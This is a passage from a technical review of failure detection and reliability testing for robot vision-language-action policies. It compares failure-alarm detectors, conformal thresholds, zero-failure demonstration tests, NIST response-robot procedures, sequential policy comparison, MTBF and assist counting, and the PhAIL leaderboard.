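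| Set-up | SAFE, area | SAFECAST, area | SAFE, F1 | SAFECAST, F1 | Always predicting failure, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

F1 combines the share of failures that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The area is an AUROC computed from nine threshold settings. These may not span the whole curve, so a value below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean the detector is worse than guessing. SAFECAST improved on SAFE everywhere, though its largest gain in area, with OpenVLA, was not statistically significant. With π0 on the real arm, both detectors had a lower F1 than a rule that predicts failure every time. They had only 14 ordinary successes and nine successes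 from altered scenes for calibration.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. The guarantee could hold only if the altered runs matched the mix of changes the robot later encounters, and nobody knows that mix in advance.

### When the failure began

An alarm that goes off after a glass has hit the floor can record the accident but not prevent it. To check whether alarms come in time, someone has to mark when each failure began.

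In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went frame by frame through 500 simulated runs for each of three policies. They marked when the robot first clearly went off course and, if it recovered and succeeded, when it recovered. Their detector first learns from rough automatic labels based on the size of the commands and the disagreement between successive chunks. It then learns from the exact times in the 15% of runs from the training tasks that it was least certain about.

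On new tasks with π0, FailureSpot distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.77 for the better version of SAFE. With π0-FAST, the scores were 0.86 and 0.82. With OpenVLA, FailureSpot was slightly behind, at 0.67 against 0.68. Much of FailureSpot's performance depended on the exact times. A π0 detector that had only the automatic labels scored between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing. One likely reason is that π0 often fails by smoothly repeating the same grasp, which a measure of unsteady commands can't distinguish from normal operation.

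Park and colleagues train their detector without marking when each failure happens. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful run. It also separates the scores before and after the sharpest rise in each failed run. With thresholds set at α between 15% and 25%, balanced accuracy on new tasks was higher than with SAFE, rising from 78% to 83% for OpenVLA and from 80% to 89% for π0. On a real arm, it rose from 80% to 91% for tasks with cubes and from 88% to 97% for kitchen tasks.

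These papers define a timely alarm differently. Gu and colleagues marked the moment when a person would take over, which came after a few tries when the robot kept missing a grasp. Ma and colleagues count the first miss as the start of failure. Suppose a robot misses a cup at 4 seconds and again at 7, and a person would take over at 10. An alarm at 8 seconds would be early by the first definition but late by the second. Ma and colleagues report that at their detector's most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure. Many alarms could still have been late, because very early ones would pull the average down.

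Very early alarms need careful interpretation too. In one simulated test with π0-FAST, SAFE flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these alarms were forecasts that the policy would do poorly in the scene, not evidence of a mistake. Such a forecast is useful to an owner who can refuse the job.

### Promising early detection as well

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train a detector only on the part of each failed run before the failure. They reason that including later steps would train it to recognize what a failed run looks like rather than what leads to one. Gemini 3.5 Flash marked the failure times from video. An alarm counts as early if it comes at or before the marked time.

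The next table gives the share of failures caught early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm unrelated to whether the robot fails would score at most 20%.

| What was new in the test | Probe, familiar | Probe, new | SAFE, familiar | SAFE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 68% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Combinations of known elements | 67% | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| Whole skills | 68% | 39% | 63% | 30% |
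| One task, real arm | 48% | 26% | 45% | 25% |

The SAFE columns show results for its recurrent version. The new probe outperforms SAFE by a wider margin as tasks become less familiar, but on a new task with a real robot arm, both detectors are only slightly better than chance.

Their threshold has to meet two limits, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. The software tries many thresholds on the calibration runs and keeps those whose results would be very unlikely if either limit were violated. With 80 successful runs and a 20% limit on false alarms, a threshold passes only if it triggers an alarm on at most six of them. Both limits then hold with 90% confidence for runs like those used in calibration. If no threshold passes, the software reports that it can't guarantee the limits.

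The next table compares methods of setting the threshold, all with a false-alarm target of 20%.

| Threshold | False alarms, familiar | Early detection, familiar | False alarms, new | Early detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Moving, as in SAFE | 18% | 54% | 31% | 47% |
| Both promises | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |

On new tasks, false alarms rose well above the target with both conformal methods, and early detection fell. The last row looks safer, partly because its thresholds are stricter, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers only the seven of 14 experiments in which a threshold passed. The promised minimum there was 35% early detection, so nearly two-thirds of failures could still get no timely alarm.

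Conformal thresholds guarantee only an average false-alarm rate, and the constant threshold averaged 19% for a target of 20%. Podolinsky and colleagues criticise conformal thresholds because the constant one met its target in only 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks. Someone with one robot and one calibration set may reasonably want a stronger guarantee that applies to their particular calibration set.

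The two guarantees also set a minimum probability that an alarm is correct. This minimum depends on how often the robot fails. It is 71% here, where about 58% of runs failed, but the same formula gives about 8% for a robot that fails in 5% of runs.

The probe also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, so that software could choose between a retry and a call for help. On new simulated tasks, its top prediction was correct in 20% to 26% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven types. The correct type was among its top three predictions in 56% to 60% of cases, compared with 43% for guessing. These predictions are too inaccurate for software to choose a response from them. In a few demonstrations, intervening after the alarm turned a likely failure into a success, for example by moving the wrist camera towards a mushroom that the gripper was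 about to miss. The team did not measure how often such corrections work.

How much warning a robot needs depends on what it is doing. In the LIBERO-X simulation used for these tests, the policy makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, and an alarm at the same step as the failure still counts as early. The ranking in simulation stayed the same when the team moved the failure times one and two seconds later as a check. Counting only alarms that come at least a second before the failure would show more directly whether a robot could stop in time. A machine that could hurt somebody needs a separate safety function in any case.

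### Alarms during clumsy successes

In nearly all of these tests, an alarm during a fumble counts as an error if the robot recovers. Gu and colleagues marked failure times only in failed runs, although they note that successful runs may also show subtle signs of failure. Park and colleagues call an alarm at a hesitation or awkward pose a false positive if the robot recovers, and their training lowers the score for such moments.

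FailureSpot is a partial exception because it labels the time between a mistake and the recovery as failing even if the run succeeds, so an alarm during that time can count as correct. But the published scores pool these moments with those from failed runs, and in the scores for whole runs, any alarm during a successful run still counts as wrong.

The choice of scoring can reverse a comparison. Imagine 100 runs with 40 failures and 60 successes. Experts would have wanted the robot stopped in every failure and in 20 of the successes, which were clumsy enough to risk damage. Detector A raises 50 alarms. Scored by outcome, its results are:

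| | Run failed | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 18 |
| No alarm | 8 | 42 |

It catches 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 30%, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. But 15 of the 18 false alarms came during clumsy successes. Scored by what the experts wanted, the same alarms give:

| | Experts wanted a stop | Experts wanted it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 47 | 3 |
| No alarm | 13 | 37 |

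The false-alarm rate is now 7.5% and the balanced accuracy 85%. Detector B catches the same 32 failures, but raises no alarms during clumsy successes and three during clean ones. It has the higher balanced accuracy, 87.5%, when runs are scored by outcome. That falls to 73% when they are scored by whether the experts wanted them stopped, because B catches only 32 of those 60 runs.

Experts wouldn't always want the robot stopped. When dropping an object does no harm, an interruption is worse than a second try, and scoring by outcome is about right. Some failures don't need a stop either, since many of the robots that failed in Navasardyan and colleagues' collection could still have finished without help.

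*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes alarms based on inconsistent behaviour and on deviations in task progress, which can be built without failed runs. Because these monitors aren't trained to ignore fumbles, they might respond more readily to clumsy successes than monitors trained on failures would. The accuracy of the inconsistency measure varies widely between policies. When Gu and colleagues tested it on new tasks, its AUROC was 0.85 for π0-FAST and 0.48 for π0.

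Setting the threshold on all successful runs can also let clumsy runs pass without an alarm. About a third of the successes that Valle and colleagues graded were low quality. Even if those runs had the highest alarm scores of all, a threshold with α = 10% would flag fewer than a third of them. An engineer could instead calibrate only on successful runs with high grades, so that α limits alarms during clean runs but not during clumsy ones. This would require grading a few dozen successful runs, and it would help only if the score rises when the robot fumbles. Training on pass or fail labels makes that less likely.

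## Demonstrating reliability from a limited number of trials

Confidence signals and alarms apply to one run at a time, but someone deciding whether to install a robot needs to know how often it will do its job over many runs. Reliability engineers estimate this from repeated trials, using fairly simple arithmetic.

### What a reliability claim has to state

The *reliability* entry (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines reliability as the "probability of performing as required for the time interval (t1, t2), under given conditions". In *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, Adams regards a reliability claim as incomplete unless it states a probability, an intended function, a time and a set of conditions. "This robot is 95% reliable" is therefore incomplete, because it gives only the probability.

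The required function is whatever counts as doing the job. Adams wants the customer to define it, because one person's success may be another's failure. A success check that passes any can held two centimetres up for five frames uses a definition that few customers would choose.

Conditions include the environment, how people use the machine, the stress on it and its maintenance. For a motor, these might be temperature and load. A learned policy also depends on conditions such as the colour of a cup, the position of a camera or the wording of an instruction.

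Engineers can express duration in hours, in cycles or, as with a car's starter, in demands. For a robot that carries out requests, one rollout is a natural demand. Measures based on running time suit robots that work continuously. The number of demands matters because a robot with 99% reliability per request has only a 61% chance of completing 50 independent requests without a failure.

Each rollout either succeeds or fails, like the launch of a missile or another of what the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) calls one-shot systems. Engineers can report the observed success rate as a best estimate of reliability. They can also report a "demonstrated" reliability, a lower limit that the data support at a chosen statistical confidence level.

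### Ten repetitions without a fault

A demonstration test uses a required reliability and a confidence level to set how many trials a machine must complete and how many failures it is allowed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed tests of this kind for response robots, which bomb squads and rescue teams control from a distance. The standards body ASTM International publishes the tests.

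In one test from NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), the robot drives along a 24-metre line, keeping the line between its wheels or tracks, then rounds an obstacle and returns. A lap counts as a fault and scores nothing, even if the robot completes it, if the line becomes visible beside the robot, if anyone touches the robot or helps its operator, or if the robot hits the apparatus hard enough that someone has to reset it.

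The test sheet requires at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one or 30 with three for "80% reliability with 80% confidence". To check this, suppose a robot's true reliability is exactly 80%, so that it has a 20% chance of a fault on each repetition. The binomial distribution gives its chance of passing a test of n repetitions with at most r faults:

P(pass) = Σ (n choose k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(n−k), for k from 0 to r

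The confidence level is 1 minus this probability. A less reliable robot would pass even less often, so 80% is the worst case to consider.

| Repetitions | Faults allowed | Chance that an 80% robot passes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.7% | 89% |
| 20 | 1 | 6.9% | 93% |
| 30 | 3 | 12.3% | 88% |

Taken alone, every row exceeds the stated 80% confidence, but testers use the rows as stages of one procedure. If there were only one stage, eight faultless repetitions would be enough, giving 83%. According to NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, a robot with no faults in its first ten repetitions can stop there, while a robot with a fault continues to 20 and, if necessary, to 30. A robot that succeeds in 80% of repetitions therefore has three chances to pass. It passes 10.7% of the time after ten repetitions, another 2.9% after 20 and another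 5.9% after 30, or 19.5% in all. The whole procedure therefore has a confidence of 80.5%, very close to the stated 80%.

The extra stages also make reliable robots more likely to pass. A robot with 90% reliability would pass a single set of ten trials 35% of the time, but it passes the staged test about 70% of the time.

Another rule in the guide weakens the result by letting developers attempt a test as often as they like and withhold the trials that went badly, although every trial after the first must have 30 repetitions. The rule encourages developers to try difficult tests, but a robot with an 80% success rate has a 29% chance of passing at least once in two trials and a 52% chance in five. A reader who sees only the successful trial can't tell how much confidence it deserves.

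NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* describes 80% reliability with 80% confidence as the typical objective and lets sponsors change it depending on how much failure is acceptable in a mission. A robot with 80% reliability fails one time in five, which may be tolerable when a bomb technician can drive it back and try again but would be unacceptable in a robot that carries soup.

### What the confidence level means

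The 89% confidence level limits how often a robot that is less than 80% reliable can pass the test. It is not the chance that a robot that passed is at least 80% reliable, which also depends on which robots are tested. If every robot in a batch were 70% reliable, a few would still pass, and none of those would meet the 80% requirement.

Reliability and confidence also need to be stated together. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) shows that a single result supports many combinations of the two. Five trials without a failure demonstrate 80% reliability with 67% confidence, 90% reliability with 41% confidence, or 99% reliability with 5% confidence. All three claims are correct, so a seller could quote whichever number sounds best. It is safer to choose the pair before the test. Engineers often abbreviate it, for example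 as R99C90 for 99% reliability with 90% confidence.

### The zero-failure rule

The arithmetic is simplest when the test allows no failures. A robot with reliability R completes n independent trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. To demonstrate R with confidence C, this probability must be no more than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

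Demonstrating 99% reliability with 95% confidence requires 299 trials without a failure, since n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07, which is rounded up. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) gives this formula and extends it to tests that allow some failures. The table applies both at 95% confidence.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
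|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many trials, so demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

A robot must be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. A robot that is exactly 99% reliable completes 299 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, and even a 99.9% reliable robot fails the test about a quarter of the time. A team that expects an occasional failure should plan a longer test that allows for one. Deciding to extend the test only after a failure gives the robot a second chance to pass and lowers the confidence, as with the staged NIST rule.

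Testing on this scale is feasible for short tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) cites an automated station that ran about 850 episodes on a robot arm in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that rate, 299 trials would take eight or nine hours and 2,995 about three and a half days. Running this many trials would be much less practical for a task that takes half an hour and leaves a kitchen to clean up.

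### What ten or twenty rollouts can support

Research papers usually report far fewer trials. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands, some of them controlled by VLA models. Only 70 gave a number of trials. Among the 39 that gave the number of real-robot trials per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) put the usual range in robot manipulation at 10 to 60 and note that papers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. So a VLA paper that reports 10 to 25 rollouts per task and no interval is fairly typical.

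The next table shows what such results demonstrate at 95% confidence, if the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use.

| Result | Observed success rate | Demonstrated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 25 of 25 | 100% | 89% |

Even 25 successes in 25 rollouts don't demonstrate 90% reliability. The robot that folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate had about five failures. That would demonstrate 98.8% reliability, but all the folds came from a single day.

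Small samples also make it hard to compare policies. Abuelsamen finds that 20 trials per policy are too few to statistically distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points. Detecting such a gap with the usual safeguards takes 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both policies start from the same conditions. That figure assumes that one policy succeeds and the other fails in 30% of pairs, a rate that researchers rarely report.

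*RaC* (2025) used 60 trials per policy for its two-armed tasks and published 95% intervals. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, ran only 10 episodes per task but warned that with so few, a success rate near 50% could be off by about 30 percentage points. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about individual tasks. Its average over all tasks is much more precise, enough to rank general-purpose policies. An average is less useful to an owner who needs a robot for one task, since a policy that always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth still averages 90%.

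Simulated trials can supplement a small number of real ones, but they can't simply replace them. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to obtain a valid interval for real performance, using paired trials to correct the simulator's bias. According to Abuelsamen, this reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when real and simulated results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated.

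### Stopping a comparison early

Checking results as they come in and stopping once one policy is clearly ahead inflates the false positive rate of an ordinary statistical test. If two policies are equally good and an evaluator applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points during the trials, they will find a significant difference at least once about 19% of the time.

Snyder and colleagues offer a method called N-SCORE that permits a check after every pair of trials. It also accepts graded scores, such as the share of subtasks that a robot completed. An evidence score X starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the software updates it:

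new X = old X × [1 + ξ × (r_new − r_old)]

Here r_new and r_old are the scores of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1. The weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, determines how much one pair can change X. The software may adjust ξ using earlier pairs, but must fix it before the next result arrives. The comparison stops in favour of the new policy when X reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5%.

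This works for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to profit from a fair game. If the new policy is no better on average, the expected value of the bracket is at most 1, so X doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts such a game with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. That limit covers every moment of the game, so checking the score more often doesn't change it.

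The paper's main theorem mistakenly reverses the guarantee, stating it as the chance that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. The proof supports the usual guarantee that, if the new policy is no better, the test will declare it better at most 5% of the time.

Graded scores help because they also use the information in failures. Suppose neither policy finishes a task, but the new one completes four of five subtasks and the old one completes one. Comparing only successes would give no information about which policy is better in this pair. With graded scores and ξ = 0.5, X grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, and twelve such pairs in a row would be enough to conclude that the new policy is better.

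Snyder and colleagues replayed results from an earlier study that ran each policy 50 times on each of five real-robot tasks and 200 times on each of five simulated tasks. The table shows how many rollouts each method would have needed to reach a decision, counting the full number where it reached none. STEP is a sequential test for success or failure, and WSR is an older method for graded scores.

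| | Original plan | STEP, success only | WSR, graded | N-SCORE, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 260 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 604 | 598 |

N-SCORE saved 43% of the real rollouts and 70% of the simulated ones. WSR did about as well, so most of the saving here came from sequential testing and graded scores rather than from the new method. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage when comparing four policies on another set of real-robot results, where it needed 1,419 trials and WSR needed 1,881.

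A policy with a higher average score isn't always more reliable. A policy that completes the whole task in half its trials and makes no progress in the rest averages 0.5. One that always stops after 60% of the task averages 0.6, although it never finishes. A policy can also outscore another and still perform poorly.

The same kind of calculation can test a robot against a fixed requirement. An engineer replaces the old policy's score with the required reliability R and counts each trial as 1 or 0. With the largest possible weight, ξ = 1/R, a success multiplies X by 1/R and a failure reduces it to zero. For R = 0.99, X reaches 20 after 299 successes in a row, the same number the zero-failure rule requires. With a smaller weight, a failure doesn't reduce X to zero, but the test takes more trials.

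### Independent trials

The binomial formulas are the same whether a robot runs on hand-written code or a neural network. They assume that trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next.

Jobs within one long run may not be independent. If a robot tidying a table for an hour knocks a cup under a cloth early on, several later jobs may fail as a result. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work without resets between jobs, warns that treating such jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. It recommends using whole runs as the unit of analysis or adjusting for the dependence, including in sequential tests.

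Correlation between outcomes can greatly reduce the effective number of trials. If a robot completes ten runs of ten jobs each, and the outcomes of jobs in the same run have a correlation of 0.3, a standard approximation gives an effective sample of 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27 jobs. A hundred independent jobs without a failure would demonstrate 97% reliability at 95% confidence, while 27 would demonstrate just under 90%.

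Repeating the same scene has a similar drawback. If both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, a hundred repeats of one scene give no more information than one trial. Real robots and flow-matching models vary from run to run, but the scene still strongly affects the result. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot agents built on GPT-6, found that the model succeeded at some tasks with certain layouts and failed with others, so running each task on one layout gave unstable scores. The study obtained steadier overall scores from 111 episodes concentrated on the most variable tasks than from 126 episodes spread evenly.

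Adding more robots to a test helps less than adding more units of ordinary machinery. Robots with the same policy share all its blind spots, whereas motors from a production line may each have different flaws. More robots can gather trials faster, but those trials must still cover a wide range of scenes.

### Conditions that match the intended use

Reliability demonstrated in a test applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose 5% of an owner's requests involve transparent objects, which the robot always drops. If the testers leave out these requests, the robot could complete 299 faultless trials and appear to demonstrate 99% reliability, even though its true reliability in that home is at most 95%. If the testers drew the 299 requests at random from the owner's actual requests, the chance that none would involve a transparent object is about one in five million.

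Random sampling can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to look for, but nobody has a complete list of the kitchens, objects and instructions that a household robot will encounter to sample from. A practical alternative is to record requests during a supervised trial period and draw the test from those. The result then holds for that period and for similar homes.

Many benchmarks use a fixed set of starting positions. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) tested its policies on its benchmark's 50 fixed positions per task and on 1,000 newly sampled configurations of the same tasks. The new configurations test whether the policies memorised the fixed positions, but not whether they can handle new kinds of task or a different kitchen.

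For claims about unfamiliar objects, the relevant sample size is the number of objects tested. A thousand attempts with ten mugs give precise results for those ten but little evidence about an eleventh. Abuelsamen calculates that an estimate accurate to within ten percentage points requires about 93 objects. Of the 40 surveyed papers that reported how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

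The NIST tests avoid the need for a representative sample by testing conditions separately. Testers vary the width of the passage, the lighting and the terrain, and a full evaluation typically covers 20 to 30 tests. A buyer can choose the tests that resemble the intended job. This would also work for VLA robots, but a robot that can handle dim light and clutter separately may still fail when it faces both.

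NIST lets developers and operators practise on the test apparatus beforehand, since its tests aren't meant to surprise anyone, but this works badly for learned policies. A human operator who practises on one staircase will probably improve on others, whereas a policy trained on the test scene may memorise it, as some models appear to have done on LIBERO. Tests of learned policies therefore need scenes that the developers have not used for training or tuning.

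### A retrained model is a new test article

Under NIST's guide, testers should identify a robot's exact configuration, down to its batteries and radio, and repeat the whole set of tests after any change. For a VLA robot, the configuration has to include the model's weights, the cameras, the control software and the number of actions the robot carries out before the model computes a new chunk.

Under the guide, robots that return with improvements have to repeat only some of the tests. That is reasonable for a stronger track or a better camera mount, because an engineer can predict what else the change might affect. The effects of retraining are harder to confine, because the same weights control every task. For example, a policy that has learned to fold towels may have become worse at picking up cups.

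Small training decisions can have large effects. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which compared four policies on one pick-and-place task, changing which weights were trained raised the largest model's success rate from 4% to 65%. Even repeating the same training recipe can produce a different policy. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* states that its intervals account for uncertainty about the test scenes but apply only to the training runs it observed.

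Choosing the version with the best test results can also make a policy look more reliable than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a policy, all with a true reliability of 80%, and tests each one ten times. There is a 90% chance that at least one will have a perfect score. If the team publishes only that result, the version appears to satisfy the NIST rule with 89% confidence, although it is no better than the other 19. The remedy is to choose a version, freeze it and test it again on new trials. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* also recommends retesting the same saved version of a model.

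Frequent updates therefore require a lot of testing. A company that retrains its model every week and wants to demonstrate 99% reliability needs at least 299 new trials a week for each task and set of conditions. It could combine old and new results with a statistical model of how much updates usually change performance, but it would need evidence to support that model. It could also reduce the number of trials by updating less often and running the full test only on versions that will go to customers.

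### Testing for clean execution

The same arithmetic works for quality if the required function is a clean run. A rollout passes only if it earns a high grade, and any lower grade or failure counts as a fault. Demonstrating 80% clean execution under the NIST rule would take ten high-quality runs in a row, 20 runs with one fault, or 30 runs with three. Demonstrating 99% clean execution at 95% confidence would take 299 high-quality runs in a row.

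Suppose a robot completes all 30 of its rollouts, but drops the object and recovers in three of them. At 95% confidence, the results demonstrate 90% reliability for finishing the task and 76% for finishing it cleanly. They still meet the 80% requirement for clean runs at 88% confidence. Current policies may be far below this level. SpatialVLA earned a high grade in 132 of its 500 pick-up attempts, which demonstrates only about 23% clean execution at 95% confidence.

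Grading errors matter more when the requirement is strict. If a grader wrongly marks down just 1% of clean runs, even a perfect robot would have only a 5% chance of getting through 299 gradings without a fault. Missed flaws make a robot look more reliable than it is. If graders overlook half of all flawed runs, a test that appears to demonstrate 99% clean execution demonstrates only 98%. Valle and colleagues' two engineers disagreed on one video in ten, which is far too often for a 99% claim.

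A written list of faults would reduce this problem. For a robot handling glasses, the list might include any drop, any collision, a second attempt at a grasp and any help from a person. Graders could check for these faults on video, and a second grader could review every run that seemed faultless. The line-following test for response robots works much like this, since a robot that strays from the line gets no credit for reaching the end.

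## Measuring time between failures

A success rate per task doesn't show how often somebody has to walk over and help the robot. For machines that work all day, engineers measure the failure rate, which is the number of failures per hour of running time, and its inverse, the mean time between failures (MTBF):

MTBF = total running time / number of failures

Mean time between failures (MTBF) applies to repairable systems, which resume operation after somebody fixes or resets them. A robot that drops a part and continues after a person picks up the part counts as repairable.

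The same success rate can mean very different things at different speeds. The table shows a robot that succeeds in 95% of its tasks.

| | 10 tasks an hour | 500 tasks an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour | 0.5 | 25 |
| MTBF | 2 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Failures in an eight-hour shift | 4 | 200 |

To run for two hours between failures at 500 tasks an hour, the robot would need a 99.9% success rate.

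*Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a VLA model from Tommoro Robotics, gives an example from simulation. The company trained one version of the model on ordinary demonstrations and another on demonstrations with faster movements between objects. Both succeeded in just over three-quarters of attempts, and the faster version completed 573 tasks an hour, compared with 251 for the ordinary one. But the faster version averaged only 39 seconds between interventions, compared with 72.

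The faster version still completed slightly more tasks per intervention, roughly six against five. Which version is more reliable depends on whether the owner measures tasks per intervention or time between interventions. The industry association SEMI includes both kinds of measure in its E10 standard for chip-making equipment, which defines mean cycles between failures alongside MTBF.

People often misread an MTBF of eight hours as a promise of eight hours without trouble. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running for a time t without a failure is

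R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

A robot with an MTBF of eight hours therefore has an 88% chance of running for one hour without a failure, but only a 37% chance of running for a full eight-hour shift without one.

### Runs that end before a failure

Tests often end while the robot is still working. Such a run is a censored observation, because it gives only a lower bound on the time to failure. Suppose one robot fails after two hours, another fails after four, and a third is still working after nine hours when the test ends. Leaving out the third robot gives a mean time between failures of three hours, and counting the end of its run as a failure gives five hours. The standard estimate, described in the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), is the total of 15 hours divided by the two failures, or 7.5 hours.

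If nothing fails, the formula divides by zero, but the test still gives a lower limit on MTBF. If the failure rate is constant, 300 hours without a failure shows at 95% confidence that the MTBF is at least about 100 hours, much as 299 successes in a row show that reliability is at least 99%.

Censoring is harmless only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how the run was going. If an operator switches a robot off because it looks about to drop something, the failure goes unrecorded and the MTBF will come out too high.

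### What counts as an assist

Most problems with a VLA robot don't need a repair. Somebody picks up the dropped object, presses a button, and the robot continues. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, summarises how the E10 standard treats such events. An assist is an unplanned interruption that a person or a host computer ends without replacing any parts except consumables. Any other unplanned interruption is a failure. The rates add up:

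1/MTBI = 1/MTBA + 1/MTBF

where MTBI is the mean time between interruptions of either kind and MTBA is the mean time between assists. A robot that needs an assist every 30 minutes and a repair every 250 hours stops every 29.9 minutes. Its maker could truthfully advertise the 250 hours.

Conventional automation has the same problem. In *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, Sickler (2019) compared manufacturers' MTBF claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours for robot arms with research on whole robot cells, which stopped every 87 minutes on average. About 80% of the stops came from conveyors, sensors and other equipment around the robot. Sickler ran a company that sold monitoring software, but it is still true that an MTBF means little unless it is clear which machine and which events it covers.

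Learned policies raise some new cases for counting assists. A robot that misses a grasp and retries by itself needs no assist, although an expert might lower its grade. An automatic reset counts as an assist under E10, even if nobody notices it. A false alarm also counts if it stops the robot. If a robot completes 100 tasks an hour and its monitor raises an alarm in 10% of successful runs, false alarms would interrupt the work ten times an hour.

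Some researchers report a different quantity under a similar name. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps with an active intervention. A robot that needs one six-minute intervention in an hour has a rate of 10%, and so does a robot that needs 36 ten-second interventions, but the second interrupts its operator every 100 seconds on average.

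An operator's workload depends on how often a robot needs help and how long each assist takes. If a robot needs help after every four minutes of running and each assist takes 30 seconds, it occupies a person for 11% of the time. One person could look after at most nine such robots, and fewer in practice, because several will sometimes need help at once.

### PhAIL and the time-to-success curve

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies this kind of measurement to learned policies on a real robot. PhAIL is a public leaderboard that Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Arkhangelskiy works for Positronic, which also makes the software that runs the tests. The company publishes video and sensor records of every rollout, so outsiders can check the results.

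The robot, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries one at a time from one bin to another. The tests covered three VLA models (π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA) and ACT, a smaller policy. Positronic trained all four on the same 449 demonstrations with each model's default settings, so careful tuning might change their ranking. The analysis includes 599 rollouts by the models and 396 by people who controlled the same arm remotely. Software chose the model for each rollout at random, and the operator didn't know which one was running.

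Arkhangelskiy times each item from the previous successful placement and plots F(t), the share of items placed within t seconds. The curve rises early if the robot is fast and never reaches 100% if it loses items, so a single curve shows both speed and reliability.

Each rollout has a time limit of 30 seconds per item. When time runs out, the robot has usually been working on an item for a while, and that attempt is censored. The Kaplan-Meier method can still use it. At each success, the software multiplies the share of unfinished attempts by

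1 − (successes at that moment / attempts still under way)

Here are eight invented attempts.

| Time | Attempts under way | What happened | Share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 8 | Success | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 15 s | 7 | Success | 0.875 × 6/7 = 0.75 |
| 20 s | 6 | Time ran out | 0.75 |
| 30 s | 5 | Success | 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60 |
| 40 s | 4 | Success | 0.60 × 3/4 = 0.45 |
| 50 s | 3 | Time ran out | 0.45 |
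| 60 s | 2 | Success | 0.45 × 1/2 = 0.225 |
| Never | 1 | Item fell off the table | 0.225 |

The estimated success rate at 60 seconds is 77.5%. Counting the two interrupted attempts as failures would give 62.5%, and leaving them out would give 83%.

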